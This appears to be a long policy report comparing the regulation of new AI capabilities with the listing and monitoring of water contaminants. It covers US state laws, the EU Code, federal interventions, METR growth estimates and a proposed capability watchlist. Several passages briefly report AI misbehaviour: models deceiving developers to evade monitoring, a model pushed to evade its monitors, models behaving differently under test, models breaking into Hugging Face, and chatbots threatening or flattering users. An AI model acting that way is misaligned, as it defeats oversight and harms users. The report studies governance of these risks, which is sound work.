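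California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the state does not set any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

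Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm: injuries or deaths after someone steals or tampers with a model, injuries or deaths from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

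These definitions allow some serious events to go unreported. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the intrusion apparently injured nobody, so California may have required a report only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A regulator might argue that an unsupervised cyberattack is itself a catastrophic risk materializing, but the law defines that risk in terms of much larger harm.

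The states differ in who can recommend changes and in how quickly developers must report an incident. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| | Dangers covered | Who can add one | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four specified risks, plus others the developer identifies | The developer, for its own models; the Commission, by updating the Code | Developers reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months |
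| California | Three kinds of conduct | The legislature | Yearly from 2027, but only of which models and companies the law covers |
| New York | The same three | The legislature | Yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| Illinois | The same three | The legislature | Yearly recommendations from 2029 |

In its review, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as the technology changes, but it has no such duty for "catastrophic risk". The omission is odd, because new kinds of danger are at least as likely as new kinds of company. The legislature can still amend the definition of "catastrophic risk" at any time.

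The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The office can recommend changes to any part of the act, including the list of dangers, and can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would improve safety and transparency. This might let it ask developers about abilities outside the definition, though a company could object that the rest of the act concerns only catastrophic risk.

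The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and examines the developer's internal controls, but does not have to assess whether the developer is looking for the right dangers.

Legislation can change a list fairly quickly. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to the governor's signature, about as long as the EU's experts took to draft their chapter. New York's lawmakers introduced their 2026 amendments on January 8, and the governor signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the amendments take effect only in January 2027, and a developer can release several new models before then.

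### A dangerous ability outside the definitions

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help a trader set off a stock-market crash without breaking any law. The crash might cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under all three state laws, this ability would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The model would not be building a weapon, committing a crime or escaping anyone's control, and the laws do not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property. The developer would not have to set a threshold for the ability, assess it or safeguard against it. It would still have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, but it could leave the ability out of the risk assessments summarized there.

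An employee who wanted to warn the authorities would also have less protection. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and the warning would concern neither. California's general whistleblower law would still apply, but it mainly protects people who report violations of the law.

New York's new office could perhaps require developers to report what they know about abilities the law does not name, and it could recommend that the legislature add those abilities to the law. Neither step would require a developer to withhold a model. In Illinois, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had fully complied with the law.

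Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to consider the ability, because economic security is one of the chapter's examples. The developer would probably find it hard to argue that the risk was not systemic, provided that weaker models could not do the same thing. It would then need tiers or other criteria, and would have to judge the risk acceptable before releasing the model in Europe. How well this worked would depend on whether the developer noticed the ability and was honest about it.

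A closed list has advantages despite this gap. Companies that face penalties need to know in advance what the law covers, and courts need a definite rule to apply. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that companies can apply before they train a model and that outsiders can verify. A duty to find unknown risks meets neither test well. It also favors companies with large legal departments, which can document an elaborate search whether or not it was thorough.

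### Federal access and an emergency ban

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, was narrower. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave three federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies were also to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models up to 30 days before release.

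The order's tests concern hacking, so a model that could crash the stock market would not be covered for that reason. Because the testing process is classified, outsiders may never learn exactly what agencies are looking for. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

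Developers do not formally need the government's permission to release a model. The legal site Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing and cites no law that would allow it. But by the time the framework was ready, the government had used another power to take two models off the market.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of one of them, Claude Fable 5. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models off the market entirely. They returned on July 1.

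The action came ten days after the executive order and about seven weeks before the agencies' deadline for defining a covered model. The government had no published list of dangerous capabilities and no threshold that the models had crossed. This emergency power is attractive because it lets officials act on an unnamed danger without waiting for a legislature. The EU's Code offers nothing as fast unless the developer agrees there is a problem or the Commission orders a recall.

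But without stated criteria, it is hard to tell whether the government acted because of the models or because of the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary, post-hoc" and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for trying to restrict military uses of Claude. It also reported Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

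Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations vetted by the government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said that such limits should not become the long-term default. The restriction suggests that the government's concerns went beyond Anthropic, although it does not rule out a political motive in the earlier case.

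Neither intervention produced a public rule that the next developer could follow. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". A developer with a worrying new model in July 2026 could guess that the government might object, but not which test result would lead it to object.

### How manipulation returned to OpenAI's list

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, then brought it back as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework it announced on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). California's law cannot explain the return, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. The EU's Code almost certainly explains it, since the new framework covers the same four risks that the Code specifies.

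OpenAI's description differs slightly from the Code's. The Code covers the distortion of people's "behaviour or beliefs", particularly through conversations of several turns in which people may not notice the persuasion. OpenAI refers only to behavior, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that gradually changed the views of individual users would fit the Code's description more easily than OpenAI's.

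The Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, but OpenAI's framework has none for manipulation, so it appears to fall short. OpenAI also does not yet estimate the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, as it does for the other three risks. OpenAI prefers to monitor influence operations after release, which may well be sound, but the Code also requires developers to test before release. The public document only summarizes what OpenAI prepares for the EU, so the version sent to the AI Office may contain more.

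OpenAI had decided that manipulation no longer belonged in its framework, but had to bring it back because it was on a legal list that the company did not control. This is not evidence that manipulation is as dangerous as the other three risks, or that OpenAI's models have become less able to manipulate people. At most, OpenAI now has to keep working on the subject and explain its progress to a regulator.

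The law may also have encouraged OpenAI to keep two documents. Under SB 53, California can penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, which gives companies a reason to include only what the law requires in that framework. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law. Its promise to halt development of a model at the Critical threshold is in the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, so California may not be able to enforce that promise. There are also innocent reasons for having two documents, such as the laws defining their terms differently from OpenAI.

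Manipulation is one of the Code's specified risks, so its return does not show that the duty to look for other risks works. OpenAI's framework is less encouraging about that duty, because its risk assessment publicly identifies only the four risks that the Code already specified. OpenAI may have considered others and found that they did not qualify, but if so, the framework does not name them or give the reasons.

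## Does the comparison between contaminants and AI hold?

OpenAI almost certainly returned manipulation to its list of risks because a European code specifies it, much as water utilities test for PFAS because EPA orders them to. Whether developers should face more duties of this kind depends partly on how closely dangerous capabilities resemble contaminants. The argument from one to the other runs as follows:

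1. Some hazards spread before anyone can measure the harm they do.
2. The companies that make them hold most of the early evidence.
3. Compulsory listing and monitoring bring evidence forward.
4. New AI capabilities resemble these hazards in the ways that matter.
5. So AI needs a similar process.

Several writers have made parts of this argument, each starting from a different material.

### Asbestos, plastics and forever chemicals

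Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared AI to asbestos at a medical conference in 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019) quotes him as saying that AI is everywhere although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that people may regret its latent effects when it is too late to remove it all. A year later, he said that AI in health care could turn out like asbestos if "done wrong", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2020). MIT students had demonstrated the danger by changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat, which Google's image software then identified with 100 percent certainty as guacamole. A hospital that used similar software to read scans might not discover such a weakness for years.

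Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* starts with celluloid billiard balls, which manufacturers introduced in the 1860s because ivory was running short. By the time scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972, whole industries depended on the material. The US published its national strategy on plastic pollution in 2024, and it is not binding. The essay predicts that AI will be just as hard to remove once it is part of everything, but notes that AI has many more uses than most inventions and more varied harms, from suicides to the water that data centers consume. AI is also harder to see than litter, since almost 65 percent of Americans do not recognize when they are using it. The essay ends by saying that nobody can claim not to have seen this problem coming, which is an odd remark in a comparison with plastics, whose harm nobody foresaw.

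Miranda Bogen, an AI policy researcher, makes the fullest comparison in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* Bogen expects many of AI's harms to build up at low doses, like those of PFAS, and to leave no identifiable victims. If software that ranks job applicants places some groups slightly lower every time, nobody could prove it from a single rejection, but the effect over thousands of applications may be large. Bogen also points out that every analogy for AI is an argument about who should be in charge of it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually want arms control, and those who compare it to electricity usually want investment. By the same reasoning, people who compare it to PFAS probably want a regulator like EPA.

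Bogen also lists limits of the comparison. The number of chemicals is fairly limited, while models keep multiplying, and a small adjustment can change how safe a model is. Restricting a system that produces text and images also raises questions of free expression that do not arise with industrial chemicals.

These writers are mostly concerned with slow harm from widespread use, whereas the companies' safety frameworks mostly cover sudden harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The published analogies therefore fit best for harms that the frameworks cover least, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. They fit less well for a model that can write exploits, because one user can do serious damage with it on the day it comes out.

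### Whether AI spreads faster than anyone can measure the harm

PFOA spread for decades before people outside the industry could measure its effects. But PFOA is an unusually bad case, and EPA has decided against regulating most of the contaminants it has ruled on. So some hazards do spread before their effects can be measured, but that alone is no reason to expect the same of any particular AI capability.

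One objection is that AI spreads slowly enough for people to notice the harm in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which describes AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. They cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow the spread of AI further where mistakes are dangerous.

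Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, which makes software for hospitals. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of failure makes hospitals wary of complex models, but the example also counts against their argument, because the tool was in use before its real accuracy was known.

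Slow adoption also protects people mainly from accidents, because a criminal can start using a model at once even if a hospital takes years to approve it.

### Who holds the early evidence

DuPont's rat studies from 1961 are the standard example of a company keeping evidence to itself, but other contaminants don't follow that pattern. Doctors knew about perchlorate's effect on the thyroid by the 1950s, and chloronitramide has no manufacturer that could have hidden evidence.

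AI companies often seem eager to publicize how dangerous their products could be. An AI company may well impress investors by announcing that its model is alarmingly capable, whereas DuPont had nothing to gain by announcing that PFOA was toxic. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, warn readers against the companies' hype. They argue that the widely reported hacking incidents were failures of security, and that talk of a "runaway model" lets a company shift responsibility onto its product.

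But a company can boast in general terms and still withhold the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. No outsider had that much access to DuPont in 1961, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

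Companies also have a reason not to collect evidence that could be used against them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice telling engineers not to mention a possible design flaw in an email, because an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. The paper also notes that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

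A bigger difference from DuPont is that an AI company may not know what its model can do. Noam Kolt observes in the Washington University Law Review that people see only the capabilities they test for, so a model may have others that nobody has noticed. DuPont already had the results in its files, while an AI company may have only the means of getting them: access to the model's inner workings, records of how people use it, and enough computing power for large tests. Forcing AI companies to disclose what they know would therefore achieve less than it would have with PFAS, unless they also had to investigate what their models can do.

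### Whether lists and monitoring bring evidence forward

There is little evidence from the United States that listing a contaminant helps by itself. The Contaminant Candidate List requires nothing of companies or utilities, and chemists found GenX in the Cape Fear River when it wasn't on any list. Compulsory monitoring has worked better, but it measures exposure, not toxicity, and for PFOA it began 13 years after 3M's public announcement about PFOS.

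Under REACH, the European chemicals law, anyone who wants to make or import large amounts of a potentially hazardous chemical must first register it and provide information about its risks. This principle is known as "no data, no market". Leigh Dodds applied it to AI in the blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), but stressed that this was a thought experiment and not a worked-out proposal.

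Regulation can also create expertise. The AI Now Institute, a research group, credits the US drug regulator with organizing a field of knowledge about medicines. It thinks AI needs this even more, because the main companies have reasons to avoid transparency. The evidence thus supports the premise when testing and reporting are compulsory, but hardly supports it for a list that imposes no duties.

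### A model is less like a molecule than like a water supply

A molecule doesn't change over time. PFOA made in 1951 is the same substance as PFOA made today, so old toxicity studies still apply, and any laboratory with a pure sample can repeat them. An AI model can change while keeping the same name, as ChatGPT did in April 2025 when an update caused it to flatter users. Models can also change abruptly. Kolt describes one that went from failing completely at logic and math questions to answering them almost perfectly, only because it was trained for longer.

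Part of this difficulty disappears if we compare the capability to the molecule and the model to a water supply. The ability to write working exploits is the same danger whichever model has it, just as PFOA is the same in Wilmington as in West Virginia. A clean sample in one town doesn't show that the next town's water is clean, and water can change from season to season, so EPA has each utility sample its own supply more than once. But capabilities have vaguer boundaries than molecules, so two evaluators might disagree about whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical.

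Unlike a water sample, a model might react to the test, as OpenAI found when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Chemists can lose a compound while preparing a sample, but a better method solves that problem. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a closer precedent. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test, and researchers noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test results with what a model does in real use, but usually only the developer has records of that use.

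Useful and harmful AI abilities also overlap. Removing PFOA from drinking water takes away nothing that customers want, but a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Kolt notes that tools for discovering drugs can also design chemical weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automated searches for software flaws tend to favor defenders. If so, restricting those searches would make matters worse. The overlap is a strong objection to copying concentration limits but a weak one to copying monitoring, because measuring an ability doesn't stop anyone from using it.

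The last difference depends on how a developer releases a model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering update and Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Nobody can withdraw PFAS from a river this way, so hosted models are easier to deal with than contaminants in this respect.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that models "spread cheaply once weights are released". Such a model resembles a forever chemical, except that it doesn't become diluted as it spreads. A regulator might accept learning some things about a hosted model after its release, but the useful time to test an open model is before its weights are released. Still, as Narayanan and Kapoor say,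 open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while closed ones make it easier to monitor how people use them.

### Seventeen doublings in five years

EPA's listing and monitoring cycles last five years, which is a long time for AI. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, mostly for software tasks. If that rate held for a given number of months,

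doublings = months ÷ 3.6

growth in time horizon = 2^doublings

For a five-year cycle, this gives 60 ÷ 3.6, or about 17 doublings. The same sum works for other intervals.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between California's default reports on internal use | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| SB 53, from introduction to signature | about 9 | 2.5 | 6 times |
| One monitoring period on the EU watch list | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |
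| PFOA and PFOS, from decision to final rule | 38 | 10.6 | 1,500 times |
| One US listing cycle | 60 | 16.7 | 100,000 times |

A five-year cycle suits contaminants because the substances stay the same while people study them. An AI list updated every five years would describe models that nobody used any more, and its tests would have stopped working long before the next edition. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test.

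Even at slower estimated rates, five years is far too long for a list to go without revision. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole record and 131 days since 2023. Those rates would give 9 and 14 doublings in five years, or growth of about 600 and 16,000 times.

None of this predicts what models will do in 2031. The best public models METR has measured have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and 17 more doublings would take them to tasks of nearly 3 million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person doing such a task, so the measure would lose its meaning well before then. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the uncertainty in human completion times moved the doubling time by less than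 10 percent. But a 10 percent change in either direction would turn a 100,000-fold increase into one of about 36,000-fold or 376,000-fold.

The rate has changed before and will probably change again. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. By November METR's figure was 27 hours, on a different, harder set of tasks, so the original guess may have been about right.

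A time horizon also doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Naam compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the trends implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's own figure (which works out to about 12 minutes). Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for any model, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

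The gap is less reassuring about hacking than about some other dangers. An exploit either works or does not, so hacking is much closer to METR's checkable tasks than to messy office work. A single doubling time could not give the right review interval for both hacking and manipulation.

### Whether to wait for evidence

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Many researchers and politicians have also called for "evidence-based AI policy." Casper and colleagues argue that such demands can make the evidence harder to get.

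They think the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can measure easily. For example, researchers can easily test whether a chatbot makes openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler bias in the words it associates with that group is much harder to detect. Past performance can also mislead when a failure would be sudden. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, its nine successful launches helped engineers discount warnings about the tenth.

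Casper and colleagues also compare these demands with earlier campaigns by industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print both statements and a 2024 letter against SB 1047 without names, and ask readers to guess which is which. The exercise is clever but proves little, because people ask for evidence in similar words whether or not they have something to hide. Sometimes they are right to wait, as EPA arguably was over perchlorate.

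A better part of their case is the distinction between substantive regulation, which restricts what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information. Of 15 such measures, they found nine fully in place in the EU in February 2025 and only one in the United States. American states have since added several, including incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

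Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Policymakers often want to multiply that probability by the catastrophe's cost and compare the result with the cost of prevention. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI catastrophes have no track record and no reliable model, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

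Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licensing, export controls or bans on releasing weights. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, so such barriers would be hard to enforce. If the barriers worked, many products would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials, for example, helps against a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a website or a textbook.

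The two sides agree on more policies than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they also use the phrase "evidence-seeking policies". Monitoring for contaminants is a similar measure, because it requires utilities to measure a contaminant but not to remove it. The history of contaminants is therefore a good argument for requiring AI developers to test and report, but a much weaker one for limiting what their models can do.

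Process rules are themselves costly, as the testing bill for perchlorate shows. AI evaluations cost more than water tests, but far fewer companies would have to run them. Developers may worry more that what they report can later be used to justify a ban. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. That is fair, but EPA became more reluctant to decide in favor of regulating after a court ruled that it could not reverse such a decision. If naming a dangerous capability automatically led to a restriction, companies and governments would have a similar reason not to name it.

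Waiting for evidence of harm is hardest to defend when a model's weights are released, because nobody can recall the model afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they recommend cautiously allowing them while governments become better prepared to change course. To change course in time, a government would have to know what the newest models could do before their weights were public.

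## What a process for new AI capabilities would need

A government can act on a dangerous capability before the model's weights are public only if the people who first notice it tell the government in time. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes an American system in which company staff, government evaluators and independent researchers would report what they found to a coordinating office. The office would sort the reports and pass them to the companies and agencies able to address the danger. The plan is modeled on cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the people who can fix it before telling the public.

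Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted Congress to put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. Each kind of risk would have its own working group, led by an agency that knows the subject, to check the reports and plan a response. For example, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency would lead the group on nuclear weapons.

By one estimate, the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle more than one a week, which seems optimistic for complicated reports. Still, the government's share of the cost would be small. Developers would pay more because they would have to do most of the testing.

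The plan mainly aims to get information to the right people, but EPA's experience suggests that this isn't enough. EPA had its monitoring results for PFOA by 2015 but didn't decide what to do about them until 2021.

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, such as chips spreading too widely to track. None has a clear point of no return, so a government that waits for an obvious signal may act too late, which is a reason to set deadlines in advance. Barnett wants developers to be required to report capabilities and incidents, and suggests that inspectors could work permanently at AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Readers who doubt that governments should ever halt AI development could still accept the reporting requirement.

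In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) focus more on what governments would do after a warning. In this kind of planning, a "capability" is something a government can do, such as shutting down a data center. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend preparing responses that would help in many scenarios. They also warn that disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold can block any action.

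### Seven stages with deadlines

A complete process would take a capability from the first report to a threshold, or off the list.

| Stage | Who acts | Evidence | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Developers must report, others may | A documented observation or a plausible route to severe harm | 15 days after a developer's discovery | Nomination goes to screening |
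| Screening | Coordinating office | Whether the harm is plausible and a frontier model could soon contribute to it | 30 days | Capability goes on the list |
| Listing | Coordinating office | A definition and the questions that tests must answer | Same day | The nomination serves as the entry |
| Required testing | Developers and outside evaluators | Results of common tests | 90 days after listing | An untested model counts as having the capability |
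| Decision | Independent board | Test results and evidence about harm | 180 days after listing | Interim measures begin |
| Threshold | Independent board | The level of ability that matters and safeguards to match | 90 days after the decision | Interim measures continue |
| Removal | Independent board | New tests or better defenses | 60 days after a request | Entry stays, and anyone affected can sue |

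The design has three kinds of ingredient:

- Published AI proposals supply the coordinating office, the compulsory reports and the working groups, all from Kraprayoon and colleagues. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supplies a board of technical experts with binding authority, and reports triggered by gains in capability. That paper is about a hypothetical government project to build AI as capable as people, so applying its ideas to private companies is a further step.
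- The chemical cases suggest duties that begin at listing, common test methods, a limited time on the list, and a right to sue over missed deadlines. Automatic interim measures are an inference from how often EPA has gone years without deciding.
- The numbers of days are illustrative. They are short because METR's measure of AI ability doubles about every 3.6 months.

Anyone can nominate a contaminant to EPA, and anyone should be able to nominate an AI capability, because users and outside researchers notice things that developers miss. Some discoveries are too urgent for the usual paperwork. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. Within a year of its launch, the time urgent reports took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a channel through which technical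 staff can dispute a safety decision anonymously, with someone else representing them.

Screening should avoid a weakness in EPA's points system, which gives low scores to chemicals that nobody has studied. The office could record "no evidence" separately from "evidence of low risk". OpenAI's framework reasonably makes a good test a condition for setting a threshold, but the office should treat the lack of a known test for a capability as a reason to put it on the watchlist.

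### An ability, a domain or general intelligence

An entry could be a specific ability, such as writing working exploits for unknown software flaws. It could be a whole domain, such as cybersecurity, or a measure of general capability.

Like EPA's entry for pharmaceuticals, a domain covers so much that a developer could test one part of it thoroughly and miss the dangerous part. Domains are more useful for deciding which working group should respond.

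OpenAI has recently argued for shared limits based partly on general capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare. Most of a language model's early training, called pretraining, consists of predicting the next token in a text. If the model gave the correct tokens in a passage probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

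loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

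On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, followed this with a broader appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

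The proposal is part of a wider discussion of "pacing" AI, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. The paper responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's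 measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that limits on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think the measure is easy to game. They observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still consider a perplexity limit better than nothing.

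Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that they depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and on its training data. It also notes that OpenAI's published scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. Pachocki acknowledged several of these difficulties, including that perplexity is not tied to any particular danger.

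Each watchlist entry should be a specific ability. Nobody can work out from a general measure, such as a perplexity score, whether a model could help make a weapon or which safeguard would stop it. General measures should determine when developers test for the ability again. Kaplan suggests tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The last two are specific enough to be entries themselves.

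The definition should describe what a model achieves, not how. If an entry were defined as "renting servers with stolen payment details", a model that broke into idle servers would fall outside it, much as DBDPE fell outside the European restriction on decaBDE. The definition should also cover a model working with tools that someone else built.

### Duties that begin at listing

A European company that sells an object containing a newly listed chemical must tell its customers from the day of listing. An equivalent rule for AI would require each frontier developer to hand over any relevant test results within 30 days, or to state that it has not looked. The developer would also have to keep its records and name someone responsible for the subject. A developer with no results would have little to write, but it could no longer benefit from avoiding the question.

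Kraprayoon and colleagues would have the reports cover the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. The reports would leave out model architecture, training data and training techniques, partly because thieves could use them to build competing systems. Leaving these out would also help address an objection developers might raise, that reports would expose their trade secrets.

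A more serious objection is that criminals would learn from a public list what to try. For many capabilities the risk is small, since companies and researchers have discussed cyberattacks and self-copying models openly for years. The dangerous details are usually in the test tasks and in descriptions of how a model succeeded, which the office could keep confidential. In biology, where even a precise name might point someone toward a method, the office could publish only a broad heading and give the full definition to developers and the working group. Too much secrecy also does harm, as the unpublished federal framework of 2026 shows, so another body should review each decision to withhold a definition.

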